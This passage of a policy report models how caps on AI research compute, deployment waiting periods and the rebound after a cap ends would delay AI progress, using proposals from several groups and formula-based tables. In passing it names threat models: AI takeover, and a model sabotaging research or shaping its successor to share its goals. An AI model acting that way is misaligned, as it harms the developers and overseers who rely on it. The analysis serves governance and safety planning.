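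This calculation also shows why followers' lags cannot settle the disagreement about α. For the tenfold gap, raising α and β together from 0.1 to 0.7 lengthens the wait only from about 11 months to 15, because most of the catching up comes from larger training runs. Telling those values apart would require knowing a lag to within a month or two, but the best measurements for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differ by six months. Parrack roughly estimates that 3.5 times the compute may make research alone about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. Nobody has measured this by comparing the two countries' developers.

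The followers show that a developer with a small fraction of the leader's compute can stay within a year of it while the leader keeps releasing models. A leader that loses chips has nobody ahead of it to copy, unless close rivals keep their chips and overtake it. Suppose one developer loses half its compute, everyone's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and the developer adopts its rivals' improvements as soon as they find them. The cut then shrinks its training runs without slowing its algorithmic progress, and it ends up three months behind its old path instead of six. Leading developers guard their best methods, so the real delay would probably be between three and six months.

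If every developer lost half its compute at once, each would find improvements the full six months later, because none could make up the loss by borrowing from others. Developers with few chips would also slow down, even if they were exempt from the cut, because they would have weaker models to train on and fewer new methods to copy.

The past few years may also be a poor guide to the next few. Until recently AI did little of the research, so a shortage of chips did little to reduce followers' research workforce. Epoch AI expects leaders will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

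## How much delay proposed caps on research compute would bring

In 2026 several groups proposed that leading developers give up research compute to slow AI down. In the plan with the clearest number, Larsen and Dean would let a company spend at most 15 percent of its compute on making AI more capable, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI research speeds itself up, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up more durable controls.

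Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. Most of the rest is used for monitoring for misuse and for other research, or sits idle. They count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They also count customer requests that the company later trains on, which use about 2 percent of compute in the example.

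### Why the delay comes to about a year

A cap that lowers research's share of a company's compute from 64 percent to 15 percent cuts research compute 4.3-fold. But the company's total compute keeps growing, and at fourfold growth a year, research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months. It then stays 13 months behind where it would have been. According to Whitfill and colleagues' equations, capability eventually falls behind by the same amount, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate.

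A frozen budget has a very different effect. In the table, the company's total compute is 100 when the limit begins and grows fourfold a year.

| Compute for capabilities research | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (64 percent) | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Capped at 15 percent | 15 | 60 | 240 | 960 |
| Frozen at the starting amount | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

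The freeze is milder than the cap for the first 13 months and much harsher after that. The slowdown factor, about 3 for a cut of this size, applies only when compute is frozen.

The 13-month delay assumes that total compute grows fourfold a year. If it grows threefold, the delay is 16 months, and if it grows 2.5-fold, as world chip sales are, the delay is 19 months. The delay also depends on the share of compute that goes to development before the cap. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between development and customers in 2025, so a 15 percent cap would have cut its development compute by a factor of 3.3, which fourfold growth would make up in about ten months.

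### The August plan and how quickly delays build up

The AI Futures Project proposed a stricter split in August 2026. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. As a stopgap, a government could require them to use all their compute for customers, which would amount to a pause.

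The project modelled the plan as starting when AI can fully automate coding. It assumed that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of compute directly on them, which raises the effective limit from 5 to 10 percent. Going from 64 percent to 10 percent is a 6.4-fold cut, which takes 16 months to make up if compute grows fourfold a year. Without the spillover from safety research, the cut is 12.8-fold and takes 22 months to make up.

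These figures give the eventual delay, which takes time to build up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer during a takeoff, defined here as the period from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Total compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute (α = 0.5).

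Suppose the developer cuts its research share by a factor of k at the start. A milestone that it would have reached after t months now takes t′ months:

2<sup>t′/12</sup> − 1 = √k × (2<sup>t/12</sup> − 1)

Halving the research share makes the 18-month takeoff last 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute did not grow, the delay would be 7.5 months. The next table applies the formula to the proposed limits for a company that starts with a research share of 64 percent.

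| Research share after the cut | Size of the cut | Delay by the end of the takeoff | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 percent | 2 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 15 percent (Larsen and Dean) | 4.3 | 9 months | 13 months |
| 10 percent (August plan, with spillover) | 6.4 | 12 months | 16 months |
| 5 percent (August plan, without spillover) | 12.8 | 17 months | 22 months |

Gan's α may be too low for a period when AI does the research, because the cap also reduces the number of AI researchers. With Greenblatt's combined exponent of 0.75, the 15 percent cap delays the end of the takeoff by 11 months instead of 9. "About a year" looks like a fair round number for the delay from this cap, as long as compute keeps growing about fourfold a year.

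### Why most of the extra time comes early

The AI Futures Project sees a serious weakness in capping research at a constant share, because most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels. The table uses Gan's model to show how large this effect could be, comparing full speed with a 15 percent cap. Capability in the model is measured by how much faster AI makes research with the same compute.

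| AI makes research | At full speed | With the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast as at the start | Month 6 | Month 10.7 | 4.7 months |
| Twice as fast | Month 12 | Month 19.4 | 7.4 months |
| Ten times as fast | Month 18 | Month 27.1 | 9.1 months |

The cap adds almost five months to the first stage and less than two to the last, when AI goes from doubling the speed of research to multiplying it by ten. The slowed developer reaches each later level when compute is more plentiful, which makes up for more and more of the original cut.

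The project would rather have the extra time late, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the models are capable enough to help with safety research and governance. One argument for spending time at lower capability levels is that competitors would have weaker models to steal or copy. A regulator that wants a long final stage has to tighten the limit as models improve. Under the August plan, the government would measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

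A June 2026 essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, suggests limiting the amount of research compute instead of its share of a company's total compute. Each company would have a hard annual cap, with a rising tax just below it and a separate limit on single training runs. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely. Because only the regulator can raise the cap, growth in a company's total compute does not gradually undo the cut.

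### Cutting early or late

The same formula gives the effect of starting the 15 percent cap before the takeoff and keeping it in place throughout.

| When the cap begins | Delay to the start of the takeoff | Extra length of the takeoff | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the takeoff | None | 9 months | 9 months |
| One year before | 7 months | 4 months | 11 months |
| Two years before | 10 months | 2 months | 12 months |

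An early cap causes a slightly longer total delay, but the developer regains most of its speed before the takeoff begins. If in January 2027 AI is about a year from automating coding, Larsen and Dean's cap would lengthen the takeoff itself by only about four months.

The case for waiting is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The AI Futures Project points out that a government planning to act later could change its mind, or that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has automated coding. Waiting would also delay the practice that regulators need. In August the project's members disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively right away, but they all wanted to try a moderate slowdown immediately.

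IFP, an American think tank, prefers a conditional rule. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. This avoids slowing AI down unnecessarily, but it depends heavily on noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed.

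### Limiting the models that do research

A government could limit which models help with AI research instead of limiting chips. The AI Futures Project's best guess was to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would permit faster progress than the project's compute plan at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones.

On Gan's full-speed schedule, AI makes research 1.5 times as fast by month 9 and ten times as fast by month 18. A company that had to use nine-month-old models would lose a third of its research speed at month 9 and 85 percent at month 18. The rule would also slow the schedule itself, so the company would not reach the tenfold speedup by month 18. Still, the loss grows as AI speeds up research, which is the opposite of what happens under a constant share, and the rule would slow the company little if AI turns out not to speed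 up research much. The rule also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both, since a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run. They think the two are close enough that advocates should push for whichever is significantly more feasible.

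The choice between a rule about models and a limit on compute also depends on what is driving progress. If AI labour caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, as METR thinks, a rule about models would target the main cause. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to extra experiment compute and concludes that the evidence favours restricting compute.

The lags that companies are discussing are much shorter than nine months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but wants speed limits on AI that improves AI. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying 14 days as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median estimates of what these measures would achieve:

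| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer period are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also modelled a six-week delay to one pre-training run while other research continued. In his model, this pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimated delay from the 15 percent cap is much longer, which fits the earlier evidence that most development compute goes to work other than final training runs.

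### What happens when a cap ends

If a cap limits only the share of compute used for research, the company keeps its chips. It uses them to serve customers while the cap lasts and can move them back to research when the cap ends. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so the move could be quick, although contracts with customers would slow it down.

Suppose the 15 percent cap lasts one year. When it ends, research compute jumps from 60 to 256 on the earlier scale. With α at 0.45, research then goes about 1.9 times as fast as it did the day before. If AI does the research and the exponent is 0.75, research goes about three times as fast.

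Most of the delay disappears within a year of the cap ending, so a lasting delay requires keeping the cap in force. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, with α and β both at 0.45, the company's methods are almost five months behind when the cap ends and about two and a half months behind a year later. Its training runs can return to full size as soon as the cap ends, so its overall capability would be only one or two months behind by the end of that year.

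The rebound can make a temporary limit worse than no limit. The June essay argues that time is most valuable in a critical window, when models are close enough to dangerous capabilities for researchers to study the risks well. If a government lifts a limit shortly before this window, developers move through it faster than they would have without any limit. The essay recommends starting the slowdown before the window, letting capabilities rise slowly during it, and holding it until further preparation stops helping.

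AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if it stops working suddenly and developers can largely catch up with where they would have been without it. A regulator can prevent a sudden stop by raising the cap in steps. Catching up becomes less likely over a long slowdown, because weaker demand for chips would also slow improvements in hardware. After a one-year cap, though, nearly all the chips that developers had ordered would probably be available.

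The AI Futures Project worries more about rebounds after international agreements than after domestic limits. An international agreement could hold back research for years, leaving a great deal of compute that developers could suddenly switch to research, which the project calls "dry tinder". Domestic limits would last a year or so at most unless other countries joined, so less of this compute would build up. In the project's scenario for an international agreement, the countries involved can destroy one another's compute if the agreement breaks down.

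### Whether customers or research should give up compute for safety

The August plan takes compute from capabilities research and gives part of it to safety research. Gan's model compares this with taking compute for safety research from the share that serves customers. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 45 percent serving customers and 5 percent in safety research. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each capability can arrive.

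Moving compute from research to safety delays the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months per percentage point moved, while taking it from customers doesn't change when capabilities arrive. The delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous model appears, but each model is also around for longer, with more chances to cause harm. In Gan's baseline the extra learning matters more, so a unit of safety compute reduces the risk 25 percent more if it comes from research than if it comes from customers.

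The delay also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will no longer need after the takeoff. Gan finds that taking compute from customers is the less harmful choice if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff. If they could use less than that, some should come from research. The conclusion also changes if research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan favours taking compute from research at a company like that.

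In Gan's model, moving compute from customer services to safety research early in the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Also allowing cuts to research compute lowers either result by less than one more percentage point, at the limit Gan sets on lost customer services. None of these probabilities are measured. Gan takes the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce that probability to 40 percent.

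If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, any cap that slows capabilities research raises the risk in this model, because people spend longer with dangerous systems and learn too little about safety to make up for it.

### Rivals and mislabelled research

The most common objection is that less restricted rivals would catch up. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project replies that American limits would slow China too, by leaving it weaker models to copy, and that the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. It also argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might just give China better models. Slowing down while improving security could even increase the American lead.

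Parrack argues that slowing down may reduce the United States' overall speed little or not at all, because its compute lead will give it more research labour as AI improves. But a 4.3-fold cut would more than cancel a leading American developer's 3.5-fold lead, leaving it with about 0.8 times the research compute of a Chinese rival that spent 64 percent of its own compute on research. The ninefold national lead would shrink to about twofold, and American companies would have to pool their chips to use it. Parrack acknowledges that the argument could also weaken if China pooled its compute and the United States could not, or if export controls failed. A 15 percent cap therefore looks tolerable for a limited time, while the leaders are still ahead, but risky as a permanent policy for one country.

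Company-level caps can cause a similar problem within a country. The June essay notes that a cap set at a fixed amount would restrict only the leaders and let smaller developers catch up. A percentage cap restricts companies of every size, although it takes more from those that spend the largest share on research.

Another objection is that safety research and capabilities research overlap, so companies could misclassify work. Only a large error would ruin the policy. If a company under a 15 percent cap used another 5 percent of its compute for capabilities research but labeled it safety research, the cut would be 3.2-fold instead of 4.3-fold, and the eventual delay would fall from 13 months to 10.

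Larsen and Dean deal with the overlap by counting mixed work as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety research, so that a company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The requirement would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and rise to 25 percent if the system worked. To avoid publishing their best code, companies may keep it out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. For either approach, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that third-party auditors check companies' regular reports on how they use their compute.
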